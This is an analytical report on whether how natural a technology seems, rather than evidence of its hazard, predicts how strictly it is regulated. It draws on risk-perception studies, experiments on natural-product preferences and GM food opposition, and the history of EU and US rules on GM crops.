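# Perceived naturalness and how strictly new technologies are regulated: GM crops, nanomaterials, synthetic biology and AI

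## The question and how it can be tested

Governments regulate new technologies unevenly. A company may need official permission to sell one product, need only a label for another, and face no specific rule for a third. Lawmakers usually justify strict rules by pointing to danger. But people also tend to trust what seems natural and distrust what seems artificial. If lawmakers share that tendency, or answer to voters who do, they could regulate two equally dangerous technologies very differently.

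In European plant breeding, for example, breeders have for decades exposed seeds to radiation to cause random mutations and kept the useful plants. More recently they have used gene editing, which changes DNA at a chosen spot. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants fall under EU law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs). According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018), that law requires a risk assessment and an authorisation, followed by traceability, labelling and monitoring. Plants from the older mutation methods stayed exempt because the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) lists mutagenesis among its excluded techniques.

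The Court held that old and new methods alike alter genes "in a way that does not occur naturally", so plants from either are legally GMOs. The older methods were exempt because they had a "long safety record". The Court reasoned that the newer ones might carry risks similar to those of inserting foreign genes, and could produce new varieties far faster. Because both counted as unnatural and only the older methods were exempt, anyone who wants to blame the stricter treatment of the newer ones on a bias towards the natural has to separate that bias from wariness of new things.

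### The hypothesis

The claim to test is that, across technologies, perceived unnaturalness predicts regulatory stringency better than evidence of hazard does. Perceived unnaturalness is how far people judge a thing or practice to be artificial or against nature, whatever its actual origin. Regulatory stringency is how much the law requires before and after it allows a product or practice.

The hypothesis is that perceived naturalness predicts strictness better than hazard does, but both could influence lawmakers at once. A technology that people find unnatural and that is also clearly dangerous is a weak test, because both explanations predict strict law. The useful cases are technologies that people find unnatural but that show little evidence of hazard, which the hypothesis predicts will be regulated strictly, and technologies that people find natural but that do cause harm, which it predicts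 will be regulated loosely. The hypothesis fails if strictness follows hazard in those cases, or if technologies that most people find unnatural commonly have no specific rules. It is also weakened if some other cause explains the differences in strictness equally well without naturalness.

The encyclopedia entry *Comparative Risk* describes a precedent for asking whether regulation follows opinion or danger. In 1986, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked 75 of its professionals to examine 31 environmental problems. They reported the next year that the agency's priorities seemed "more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks". This is decent evidence that public opinion can steer an agency away from its own experts' estimates, but it doesn't show what shapes that opinion.

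Even a strong correlation between perceived unnaturalness and strict regulation would not show which came first, because a warning label or a long approval procedure may itself make a product seem strange. So it matters in each case whether public unease came before the law.

### Hazard, risk and what sets off a law

Hazard is the capacity of a thing to cause harm. Risk also includes how likely and how large the harm is. *Cultural Theory and Risk*, a review article, gives the technical definition of risk as R = PM, probability times magnitude. By this formula, an industrial plant expected to have one accident every 1,000 years, killing 100 people, has a risk of 0.1 deaths a year. A tool that kills one person every ten years has the same risk, though few people would feel the same about the two.

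The hypothesis refers to hazard because nobody has a good estimate of P for a young technology. The available evidence is laboratory work, field trials, expert assessments and whatever record of injuries has built up. This complicates the whole comparison, because a technology with a short record will show little evidence of hazard even if it later proves dangerous. A regulator who is strict in the meantime may be acting out of caution rather than bias.

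Monaco (2024), in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases in the Choice of Risk Triggers*, uses the term "risk triggers" for the features of a product or process that make a law apply to it, and concludes that the main ones for GM and novel foods in the EU are novelty and unnaturalness. Rules are process-based if the trigger is how the product was made, and product-based if the trigger is a characteristic of the finished product. The EU's 2001 Directive is process-based because whether it applies depends on how the genes were altered.

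The EU has now moved part of the way to a product-based approach. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes the new regime for gene-edited plants as based on their final genetic make-up, not on how breeders made them. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), edited plants that "could also occur naturally" or could come from conventional breeding will count as conventional plants, on the ground that their risks are comparable. The regulation applies from 17 July 2028. Until then, according to the European Commission, edited plants stay under the existing GMO rules. A product-based rule is not automatically a hazard-based one, since edited plants still qualify for lighter treatment here through their resemblance to nature.

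### A scale for strictness

Comparing laws on seeds with laws on software requires a common scale. The one below is specific to this comparison and has no official standing.

| Score | What the law demands |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | No specific rule |
| 1 | Voluntary guidance |
| 2 | Notification, reporting or labelling |
| 3 | Case-by-case approval beforehand |
| 4 | Ban or moratorium |

Prescription antibiotics, for example, score 3 because in the EU and the United States a company cannot sell a new one until a regulator has reviewed the evidence for that particular drug. Labelling duties alone would score 2, but the highest step that applies sets the score.

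The scores only rank strictness, so a 4 is stricter than a 2 but not necessarily twice as strict. General rules on liability or food safety still apply to a technology that scores 0. Step 3 includes both systems that approve products routinely and systems that almost never do. Monaco cites earlier work showing that member states' votes on GM crop authorisations almost always match positions they already held, whatever the EU's food safety authority has concluded. An approval system that works this way can come close to a ban.

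The scale also leaves out timing. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, measure precaution as stringency combined with earliness, meaning how soon a government acts on a risk that is still uncertain. By that measure, a rule scored 3 is more precautionary if it was imposed before any sign of harm than if it followed a disaster, so the rule's date should be recorded with its score.

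### How psychologists measure what people fear

The standard way to study public feeling about hazards is the psychometric method, which the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues developed in the 1970s. People rate many hazards on many scales, and researchers look for patterns in the ratings. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) is the best-known account of the method.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the original 1978 study with few changes, using 83 US residents recruited online. The participants judged 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, motor vehicles, vaccinations and skiing. Some ranked them by risk of death, gave the least risky a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that something twice as risky got a 20. The others did the same for benefits. Everyone then rated all 30 on nine seven-point scales. These covered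 whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, how far personal skill can avert it, how new it is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, how much gut-level dread it causes, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

Averaging the ratings over participants gives a table of 30 hazards by nine scales. Many of the scales rise and fall together, which suggests that they reflect a smaller number of underlying qualities. Factor analysis looks for these qualities by modelling the average rating of hazard i on scale j as roughly a_j × D_i + b_j × U_i, where D_i and U_i are the hazard's positions on two hidden dimensions, and a_j and b_j are the weights of those dimensions in that scale. Each hazard is then described by two numbers instead of nine.

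Slovic and his colleagues named the two dimensions dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk is how uncontrollable and catastrophic a hazard feels, including fatal consequences and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. Unknown risk is how new and unobservable a hazard seems, including delayed effects and gaps in scientific knowledge. These dimensions help explain why perceived risk doesn't match the number of deaths. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants gave nuclear power an average risk score of 64 and motor vehicles 50, although motor vehicles kill and injure far more people. They gave prescription antibiotics only 20, although antibiotics score 3 for regulatory stringency, so regulation can be strict even when perceived risk is low.

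The dimensions have held up fairly well. Fox-Glassman and Weber found the same two after almost 40 years, with dread now carrying more weight. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, tested 382 people on 24 activities, including nine tied to current worries such as global warming and fake news. The two factors appeared again in the averaged data, but support at the individual level was only modest. That matters less here than it would in psychology, since laws respond more to public opinion than to individual views. Participants also tended to see beneficial activities as low in risk and risky ones as low in benefit. If a general like or dislike of an activity drives both ratings, it may also drive ratings of naturalness.

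### Why unnaturalness may be a separate dimension

None of the nine scales measures whether a hazard seems natural, so factor analysis of the ratings could not identify naturalness as a dimension. In *Factors in Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (2000) added a factor of "unnatural risk" and found that it considerably improved the psychometric model. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, Sjöberg (2002) named "tampering with nature" as one of the elements missing from the standard account. Hoogendoorn, Sütterlin and Siegrist (2021) conclude in a later review, *Tampering with Nature*, that it is a strong predictor of perceived risk and acceptance, and sometimes the strongest. They also found very little systematic research on it and no clear definition. In one attempt to define the concept more precisely, *The Aversion to Tampering with Nature (ATN) Scale*, Raimi, Wolske and colleagues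 (2020) developed a short questionnaire over four studies to directly measure people's discomfort with altering the natural world.

The 30-item data give some reason for doubt. Food colouring and food preservatives, both obviously artificial, tied with contraceptives for the lowest perceived risk, at 17. Artificiality clearly does not always frighten people, but this is weak evidence because participants were judging the chance of death, not whether they approved.

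Novelty is harder to rule out, as the 2018 ruling showed, because unnatural things are so often new. EU law on novel foods separates the two. Any food that Europeans did not eat in significant quantity before 15 May 1997 can count as novel. But Monaco points out that a food from farming, hunting or gathering, with a history of safe use in a country outside the EU, can go through a quicker notification procedure, roughly a 2 on the scale, unless the food safety authority or a member state raises a justified safety objection. A food grown from cell culture needs full authorisation, a 3, even if people elsewhere have eaten it for years. Both foods are equally new to Europe, so I would expect lawmakers averse only to novelty to treat them alike.

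A further difficulty is that people mean different things by "unnatural". The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Ideas about naturalness in public and political debates* (2015) examined British media articles, parliamentary debates and the reports of campaign groups and scientific bodies. It concluded that "natural" and "unnatural" often act as "placeholders" for other concerns, and it sorted the ideas behind them into five accounts. One is sceptical of any link between nature and value. The other four appeal to the wisdom of nature, natural purposes, disgust, and God. Speakers mostly used "natural" neutrally, but they often used "unnatural" to mean that something was wrong. A survey question about how unnatural a technology is may therefore pick up disapproval that has another cause, such as distrust of the company selling it.

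### Rival explanations

Several other causes could produce strict or lax law:

- Low trust may be at work, since people whose regulators have failed them before tend to want tighter rules; David Vogel, in an essay for the French institute IDDRI, lists regulatory failures among the causes of Europe's newer strictness.
- Established industries may lobby against a disruptive newcomer, or for light rules on their own products.
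- Existing statutes and procedures may decide the matter, because a new product lands in whatever legal category is already there.
- Countries may differ in political culture, meaning the shared beliefs and values that shape political behaviour.
- Legislators may simply back whatever serves their own interests.
- Particular crises, and the people and institutions involved in them, may explain each rule separately, which is the view Wiener and colleagues take of differences between Europe and the United States.
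- Novelty or dread may do the work that the hypothesis assigns to unnaturalness.

Some of these can operate together with a bias towards the natural. For instance, a food company facing a new competitor has an incentive to call the competitor's product unnatural. Monaco's evidence is that the EU's triggers match the biases found in studies of consumers. The hypothesis predicts this match, but the match cannot show that the biases caused the law.

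### Scoring the cases

Each technology gets three scores. Perceived unnaturalness is rated low, medium or high, based on surveys and experiments about that technology. Evidence of hazard is rated on the same scale, based on scientific assessments and recorded harm. Regulatory stringency is scored from 0 to 4, separately for jurisdictions whose laws differ.

The choice of cases limits what the scores can prove. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, criticised earlier research for drawing broad conclusions from a few prominent examples. They compiled a list of 2,878 risks, drew 100 at random, and scored whether Europe or the United States regulated each one more strictly in each year from 1970 to 2004. On average, they found no significant difference. Vogel, working from selected cases, had argued that Europe overtook the United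 States in strictness after about 1990.

This report compares GM crops, gene-edited plants, nanomaterials, synthetic biology, cultivated meat, herbal supplements and AI. Most of these are prominent, and several were included because people argue about whether they are natural, so the sample is not random and favours the hypothesis. The hypothesis is probably wrong if it fails for these cases, but even if it holds for them, it may not hold for the many hazards that nobody thinks of as natural or unnatural, such as ladders or motorcycles.

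## What experiments show about unnaturalness and judgements of risk

If people object to a technology because it is unnatural, they should still object when they believe it is safe. Psychologists have tested this mostly with food, by telling people that a natural product and an artificial one are equally good and asking which they would choose.

### Preferring the natural when nothing else differs

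Rozin, Spranca and colleagues (2004), in *Preference for natural*, asked undergraduates and a representative group of American adults to choose between natural and non-natural options. They distinguished two kinds of reason for choosing the natural option. Instrumental reasons concern its effects, such as better health or less harm to the environment. Ideational reasons are beliefs that natural is better in itself, morally or aesthetically.

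Participants often said they preferred natural products because they were healthier, so the researchers told them that the natural and non-natural versions were equally healthy or, for medicines, equally effective. The great majority of those who had preferred the natural version still did. A majority still preferred it when told that the two were chemically identical. This is good evidence that people prefer natural products partly because of the idea of naturalness itself, although some participants may not have believed what the researchers told them.

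The preference for natural products was weaker for medicines than for foods. In *Consumers prefer "natural" more for preventatives than for curatives*, Scott, Rozin and Small attribute this gap to the product's purpose. People usually assume that natural products are safer but less potent, and safety matters more to someone preventing an illness than to someone trying to cure one. When the researchers described natural products as riskier and more potent, people preferred them more for cures than for prevention. So people also use naturalness as a rough guide to safety. If public feeling drives law, unnatural foods should face more regulatory pressure than unnatural treatments.

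Rozin (2006), in *Naturalness judgments by lay Americans*, tested whether people judge naturalness by what a thing contains or by what has happened to it. He recruited 196 adults waiting at Philadelphia's main train station. About half rated water and the rest rated tomato paste, on a scale from 0 (a plastic toy car) to 100 (a tree on a mountain that no human has visited). One set of questions described pure spring water, then the same water with 0.1% natural minerals added, then the same water with those minerals removed. Participants rated the last water about 30 points less natural than the first, although the two were identical. Tomato paste lost about 20 points when someone added sugar and took it out again. The results were similar when the removal came first.

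Each participant rated all three versions in a row, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference. Acceptance of the product fell less than perceived naturalness did, by 5.5 to 7.8 points for water and 14.5 to 16.1 for tomato paste. A large fall in perceived naturalness can therefore have a modest effect on acceptance.

In earlier work, Rozin found that Americans consider a cocker spaniel only modestly less natural than a wolf, despite the selective breeding between them, but consider an organism with a single inserted gene far less natural. Process-based rules such as the EU's 2001 Directive also distinguish selective breeding from gene insertion. This fits the hypothesis that perceived naturalness affects regulation, but the drafters may have had other reasons for the distinction.

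### Tampering with nature as a predictor of perceived risk

Food might be a special case, because people put it in their bodies. In a paper separate from his work on "unnatural risk", Sjöberg (2000) studied nuclear technology with two large surveys of the public, one about nuclear waste and the other about a disaster like Chernobyl. One of the surveys also covered politicians involved in environmental issues.

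He compared "tampering with nature" with the dread and novelty dimensions of the standard model by putting them into one regression equation, roughly:

perceived risk = a + b₁ × dread + b₂ × novelty + b₃ × tampering

Each coefficient measures how much perceived risk changes with one factor while the others stay fixed. Tampering predicted perceived risk much more strongly than the older dimensions did, and they lost most or all of their predictive power once the equation included tampering. This is the best evidence that unnaturalness is distinct from dread and novelty.

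Sjöberg's idea of tampering covers activities that people see as both unnatural and immoral, so it may capture general moral disapproval of nuclear power. Also, people who already fear nuclear waste may agree with almost any criticism of it.

Wolske and co-authors surveyed 980 US adults about ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air and found that here too, support depended partly on how much each method seemed to tamper with nature.

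### Absolute moral opposition to GM food

Some people express absolute moral opposition to a technology, meaning they say they would oppose it whatever its risks and benefits turned out to be.

Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, surveyed 1,022 people who matched the United States population on age, gender and income, and kept the 859 who passed two attention checks. Participants said whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". After the researchers excluded 56 people with contradictory answers, 515 of the remaining 803 (64%) were opposed. Of those opponents, 366 (71%) were absolutely opposed, meaning they also supported prohibition regardless of benefits and risks. They made up 46% of the 803. The question covered animals as well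 as plants, so it may have found more opposition than a question about GM corn alone would.

Participants also read short scenes about someone eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk, and rated their disgust from 1 to 9. Absolute opponents averaged 5.48, other opponents 4.42 and supporters 2.62. The gap between absolute opponents and supporters is about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychological study. Disgust also correlated with support for legal restrictions, such as a national ban on sales (r = 0.36). After the researchers controlled for perceived risks, perceived benefits and trust in institutions, disgust still predicted this support (standardised coefficient 0.12), but perceived risk was a much stronger predictor (0.55).

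In a pilot study, 355 online workers rated ten arguments for GM food, including that it could prevent blindness among the world's poor. Absolute opposition was 35% among people asked before reading the arguments and 29% among those asked afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The finding holds outside the United States. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) surveyed 1,599 people in nationally representative samples. Among opponents, 81.3% in the United States, 87.4% in Germany and 93.1% in France said consequences would not change their minds. These opponents were also more in favour of restrictive policies and more willing to campaign for them. They may still be open to persuasion, since Inbar and colleagues reported in a 2019 conference talk that opposition responds to arguments that address people's moral objections.

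Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the American data and rejected the idea of absolute opposition. They pointed out that most people would ban child prostitution whatever its supposed benefits, but that they would do so because it harms children. They argued that, similarly, people who say they would ban GM food regardless mostly believe that it causes harm and can't seriously imagine a version that doesn't. Among the absolute opponents, perceived risk strongly predicted support for restrictions (0.56), while disgust did not significantly predict it (0.08). Gray and Schein concluded that perceived harm explains 30 times as much as disgust.

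That ratio is too high. It was calculated by squaring the coefficients, which works only if the predictors are uncorrelated, and people who feel disgust at GM food also tend to think it risky. When the overlap is divided among the predictors, perceived risk accounts for about 30% of the variation in support for restrictions and disgust for 8%. Disgust matters more in distinguishing absolute opponents from other opponents, where it has about 2.7 times the weight of perceived risk.

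I think "absolute" overstates what the survey can show. Most of these opponents also think GM food is dangerous, and nobody knows whether they would still oppose it if they no longer believed that. But their belief in the danger could itself come from the feeling that GM food is unnatural. Either way, evidence of low hazard would not be enough to end the opposition quickly.

### Burgers and climate technologies

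Gonzalez Coffin, Eichhorst and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived naturalness predicts public support for sustainable protein technology*, compared six kinds of burger, including cultured beef, which producers grow from animal cells without raising and slaughtering cattle. In March 2022, 1,005 US adults read a mock newspaper article describing all six. Each then rated three of them, chosen at random, from 0 to 100. The average ratings were:

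| Burger | Naturalness | Perceived risk | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cultured beef | 34 | 54 | 49 |
| Plant-based, with protein from engineered yeast | 39 | 46 | 53 |
| Plant-based, processed to mimic beef | 42 | 42 | 58 |
| Traditional veggie | 51 | 36 | 63 |
| Grain-fed beef | 50 | 49 | 58 |
| Grass-fed beef | 62 | 39 | 58 |

Participants rated cultured beef lowest on naturalness and support, and highest on risk. But support did not always rise with naturalness. Participants rated grass-fed beef 13 points more natural than grain-fed beef but supported the two equally. They supported the plant-based burger that mimics beef as much as either, although they rated it less natural than both.

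Across all the ratings, controlling for the type of burger, each extra 10 points of naturalness went with 3.9 extra points of support. When the researchers added perceived risk and benefit to the regression, this fell to 0.9 points. They concluded that naturalness works partly by making a food seem safer and more beneficial. The 0.9 figure may be too low, because one of the benefit questions ("This is beneficial to society") is so close to one of the support questions ("Society should support this") that the answers will track each other and leave little for naturalness to explain. Familiar burgers also seemed more natural, so the ratings still partly mix unnaturalness with novelty.

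The survey could show only correlations, since the researchers did not vary how natural each burger seemed. A follow-up by the same lead author, published in *Communications Earth & Environment* in 2026, did vary this for climate technologies. In the first of its two parts, 1,000 US adults said whether they would support using tax money to deploy each of ten technologies at scale. These were six ways of removing carbon dioxide and four low-carbon energy sources, according to the University of Michigan's *Clearing the air* (2026). Perceived naturalness predicted support even after the researchers accounted for risk, benefit, fear, familiarity and understanding, and it was a stronger predictor than any of them, according to the magazine Nautilus. The relationship also held across political parties.

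Protein Production Technology's *Perceived ‘naturalness’ shapes public support for cultivated meat and other climate technologies* (2026) reports on a study that tested naturalness framing, which means presenting a technology as like or unlike what happens in nature in order to win support or rouse opposition. In the second part of the study, the researchers chose four technologies from the extremes of the naturalness ratings and changed how they described them. For example, they compared machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to plants drawing it in through their leaves. According to the article, such comparisons raised support for all the technologies tested, which did not include cultured meat.

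This is stronger evidence than the burger survey because the technologies stayed the same and only the descriptions changed. It still doesn't fully isolate naturalness, since comparing a machine to a leaf also makes the machine easier to understand and more pleasant to think about. The tax question is useful because it asks about public policy, which is closer to law than food choices are.

### Why people might react this way

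Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, which make different predictions about which technologies people will object to and what could change their minds.

Essentialism is the intuition that every species has a hidden inner nature that makes its members what they are. Swiney, Bates and Coley, in *Cognitive Constraints Shape Public Debate on the Risks of Synthetic Biology*, argue that people treat genes as carriers of this essence, so a foreign gene seems to change what the organism is. In an experiment they describe, participants thought adding one mouse gene to a plant was more wrong than adding one from a similar plant, and that the result was riskier to eat. Scientists widely agree that the risk from eating a modified organism depends on what the change does, not on where the gene came from.

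A gene that does not exist in nature fell between the two on both questions. Participants were less bothered by an artificial gene than by a natural one from a mouse, which suggests that they object more to mixing kinds of organism than to artificiality. In contrast, Rozin had found that the source of an inserted gene made very little difference to how natural people rated the organism. The studies asked different questions, and naturalness ratings may not capture everything people find wrong.

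Disgust is another possible explanation, and it should matter most for things that people eat or that seem able to contaminate them. Scott and colleagues tested whether any strong moral objection produces disgust by also asking about fishing that kills dolphins. On that question, anger distinguished absolute opponents from other opponents, but disgust did not. Gray and Schein replied that far more people oppose killing dolphins than oppose GM food, and that anger and disgust were too closely correlated in the dolphin answers to separate. It's also unclear whether disgust is the right word, since worry and suspicion may be much more common when people think about GM food.

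A simpler explanation is affect, a quick feeling that something is good or bad, which then influences how people judge its risks and benefits. *On the nature of naturalness* (Nawaz and Satterfield, 2022) cites an experiment in which people rated conventional and GM corn for naturalness and for the feelings they aroused, and the two sets of ratings matched closely. If this explanation is right, calling something unnatural might express little more than dislike.

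Sacred values are values that people refuse to trade for money or other benefits. The sign of a sacred value is that people judge allowing a little of something to be as wrong as allowing twice as much. Inbar and colleagues found this pattern more often among opponents of GM food who said consequences would not change their minds.

These accounts can all be partly true, but some apply to more technologies than others. People apply essentialism to living kinds and not to human-made objects, so it could help explain strict rules on GM crops but not on nanomaterials or AI. Disgust should be weaker for a technology that nobody eats or touches. People can feel positive or negative affect towards any technology, and a pleasant description should improve it, as happened with the climate technologies. If people object because of sacred values, better evidence of safety should make little difference,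 as the pilot with pro-GM arguments suggests. None of the experiments described here compares all four accounts on the same technology.

### A Swiss study with mixed results

Bearth and Fischer (2026), in *Uncomfortable trade-offs in plant protection*, asked people in German-speaking Switzerland about ways to protect potatoes from blight. In their first study, each of 965 participants read about one of four methods: a synthetic fungicide, a natural fungicide, a gene transferred from a wild potato, or an edit to the potato's own genes.

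The genetic methods did not score lower than the others, which suggests that people don't particularly dislike gene technology. Across eight versions of the description, average acceptance ranged only from 59 to 66 out of 100 and perceived naturalness from 52 to 62, with no significant differences. Calling a method "gene technology" or "genome editing", or leaving it unnamed, made no difference either.

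In the second study, 1,061 people rated several methods one after another, and their ratings differed clearly. They rated natural fungicides as the most natural and acceptable, followed by synthetic fungicides and then the genetic methods. People may need something to compare a technology with before its unnaturalness counts against it. The genetic methods this time included mutagenesis, an older technique, which participants rated about the same as gene editing and gene transfer.

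In the second study, the word "natural" also affected acceptance. Before the comparison, each participant read about one fungicide. Average acceptance was 72 among those who read about a "natural fungicide" and 50 among those who read about copper, which is a natural fungicide. Participants accepted copper no more readily than the synthetic product.

When participants had to choose one method, 44% chose copper or another natural fungicide. Gene transfer from a wild potato came next at 18%, compared with 8% for synthetic fungicides, although participants had rated synthetic fungicides higher than gene transfer. A further 13% preferred to leave the potatoes unprotected and accept the losses. The reversal between ratings and choices means that neither is a very reliable guide to what people would accept in practice.

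### Several concerns behind one word

Most of these experiments treat naturalness as a single quantity, which Nawaz and Satterfield think is a mistake. They reviewed definitions from philosophy and found three broad kinds. Something can be natural as opposed to artificial, for example because it is free of human influence. It can be natural as opposed to abnormal, because it fits an organism's purpose or resembles what existed before. Or it can be natural in relation to people, because it is familiar or supports their way of life. They also describe interviews and focus groups in which people who called GM organisms unnatural were worried about the pace of change, or about a move towards a way of life they disliked.

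The five accounts of "natural" and "unnatural" that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics identified make quite different claims:

- **Neutral or sceptical:** there is no strong link between being natural and being good.
- **Wisdom of nature:** evolved processes deserve trust, and new science is risky when it ignores them.
- **Natural purpose:** people, animals and plants have functions or essences that determine what is good or right for them.
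- **Disgust and monstrosity:** some technologies provoke revulsion or horror, or call up ideas from science fiction.
- **God and religion:** some technologies distort a divine order or go against God's will.

The Council found almost no value-laden uses of these words in scientific organisations' publications, although such uses were common elsewhere. It warned that people may misunderstand one another as a result, and advised policymakers not to use the words without explaining the values behind them.

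These differences matter for the hypothesis because people with different objections could give a product the same score for unnaturalness. An appeal to the wisdom of nature is a claim about risk, and it could be reasonable for a technology with a short record. Evidence about hazard has little bearing on the objection that a technology goes against God's will, which is not a claim about risk. The burger survey also mixed meanings, since its naturalness score averaged answers about whether a food was natural, whether it was artificial, whether humans had altered natural processes and whether it relied on science-based technology.

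### Attitudes are not laws

These researchers all measured attitudes, mostly those of ordinary citizens in a few rich countries. Sjöberg came closest to studying lawmakers when he surveyed politicians, but he asked about perceived risk, not how they would vote. People can also support a ban on GM food in a survey without having to deal with the higher prices or angry farmers that a real ban can cause.

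People can strongly object to a technology that is widely used. Most Americans in the survey by Scott and colleagues opposed genetic engineering, but many of them probably eat GM corn or soybeans, which are in many packaged foods in the United States. The law can also treat technologies differently when the public sees them as equally unnatural. Swiss participants rated irradiated and gene-edited potatoes as about equally unnatural, but the law in the neighbouring EU has treated the two very differently.

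## Genetically modified crops in the European Union and the United States

Farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996. Most of these crops are engineered to resist insects, tolerate herbicides, or both. Insect-resistant varieties make a protein that kills certain pests. Herbicide-tolerant varieties survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field without harming the crop.

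American and European regulators have assessed many of the same GM varieties. The seeds and the food made from them are the same in both places, though local conditions differ, such as which wild plants can cross with a crop. Differences in hazard therefore can't explain much of the gap between the two sets of laws.

### The American path

In 1984 the White House set up a working group to decide whether existing American law could cover products of genetic engineering. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) concluded that it mostly could, with some extra requirements for certain microbes. The group saw the new techniques as an extension of older ones that could produce similar or identical products. It also thought that existing laws would protect the public sooner than a new statute, and that no single statute would suit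 products as different as drugs and pesticides. Another stated aim was to avoid "impeding the growth of an infant industry", so industry interests, one of the rival explanations for how strict regulation is, were part of the American approach from the start.

The framework divided regulation by product. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) handles risks to plants, the EPA handles pesticides, including those that plants produce, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles most food.

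The FDA's *Statement of Policy* of 1992 treated GM foods in principle like foods from any other new plant variety. It described breeding techniques as a continuum from ordinary crosses through mutagenesis to gene insertion, and based a food's legal status on its characteristics, whatever the method. Producers are responsible for safety, and the FDA can act against an unsafe food already on sale. An added substance needs formal approval beforehand only if its characteristics raise enough doubt about safety. The FDA also noted that ordinary plants contain poisons, such as the compounds in cassava that release cyanide if people prepare it badly. In 1996 the agency added a voluntary consultation procedure before a food goes on sale, and it confirmed that approach in 2024.

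USDA's rules are stricter. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) describes a system in which an engineered plant becomes a "regulated article" if it contains genetic material from a plant pest, or if USDA decides that it is likely to be a pest itself. The developer then needs a permit for field trials, or in some cases only has to notify the department. The developer can petition to free the plant from these controls, and USDA then compares its pest risk with that of an unmodified plant. If the plant is not a pest, USDA must release it and has no power to regulate it further.

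In 2020 USDA replaced this system with one that exempted some plants that conventional breeding could have produced. A federal court struck down the new rule in December 2024, and USDA returned to the old petition process. In November 2026, for example, it invited comments on a petition for an insect-resistant corn from the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred. According to Bergeson (2026), in *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*, the department's draft assessment found that the corn was unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than the unmodified corn.

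USDA's rules are only partly product-based, although American officials describe their system that way. Only a genetically engineered plant can become a regulated article, so a plant bred with radiation does not qualify, whatever its traits. The United States thus singles out genetic engineering despite its reputation for lighter regulation. This fits the hypothesis that perceived naturalness affects how strictly technologies are regulated, but wariness of new techniques would explain it equally well.

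The United States also requires food companies to disclose "bioengineered" ingredients. The current rule exempts foods in which the modified material is undetectable and lets companies use a digital link instead of words on the packet. Begley and Schultz (2026), in *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline to Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule Disclosure Provisions*, report that a court will void both provisions at the start of 2028.

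GM crops have covered more than 90% of US corn, soybean and cotton acreage since 2023, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Biotechnology in U.S. Crop Production*.

### The European path

In 1990 the EU adopted a new law, Directive 90/220, which applied to any genetically modified organism and so was process-based from the beginning. Companies needed approval for each product, and member states could object to an application or ask for more data.

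This procedure gave opponents a way to stop approvals without changing the law. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us ...* (Mohorčich, 2018) describes how campaign groups such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth looked for governments that were already cautious, including those of Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg. They gave these governments scientific papers and put them in touch with critical scientists. By 1998 there were so many objections and requests for data that approvals had stopped.

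In June 1999 several governments made the standstill deliberate. As the environmental news service edie reported at the time, they said they would authorise no GMO until someone had shown that it did not harm health or the environment. That standard is very hard to meet, since nobody can prove the complete absence of harm. The governments also spoke of a need to restore public and market trust.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. The EU denied that there was any moratorium. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that there had been one from June 1999 until August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel. The summary by the USTR, the US government's trade office, which brought the American complaint, sets out the rest of the findings:

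- The moratorium had caused undue delay, and so had the handling of 24 of the 27 individual products in the case.
- The EU had not broken the other trade rules that the complainants cited against the moratorium, including the duty to base measures on a risk assessment.
- National bans on products that the EU had already approved did break that duty, because none of them rested on an adequate risk assessment.

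The panel therefore objected to the EU's delays but did not find its approval law too strict. By the time of the ruling, the EU had resumed approvals under new rules, and a spokesman quoted by CORDIS, the EU's research news service, called the situation "fundamentally different".

The new rules, which date from 2003, cover approval, labelling and traceability (records that follow a GM product through the supply chain). The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses each crop, and then the member states vote. They usually fail to reach the required majority for or against, so the European Commission decides. In August 2021, for example, the Commission approved seven crops and renewed three approvals after EFSA had assessed them all favourably and the member states had deadlocked, according to a notice reproduced by the University of Reading. The same thing happened with four crops in December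 2025. Approvals last ten years, and these allow imports for food and animal feed but not cultivation. Import-only approvals can still require companies to monitor their crops. One for maize, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, requires a plan for monitoring environmental effects and a yearly report on the results.

The EU is strictest in practice about cultivation. Between 1990 and about 2015 it authorised three GM organisms for planting, and by the end of that period only one was left, an insect-resistant maize called MON 810. It covered 1.5% of the EU's maize land, according to a document on EU Monitor. The system can also be slow. The company applied to renew MON 810's authorisation in 2007 and EFSA gave a favourable opinion two years later, but the member states did not vote for about a decade, according to Inf'OGM, a French watchdog site.

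EUbusiness lists six countries that banned MON 810 on their own territory: Austria, Hungary, France, Greece, Germany and Luxembourg. The law at the time allowed such bans only if a country had new evidence of risk or faced an emergency. The European Commission acknowledged in 2015 that no country using this clause had ever produced new evidence.

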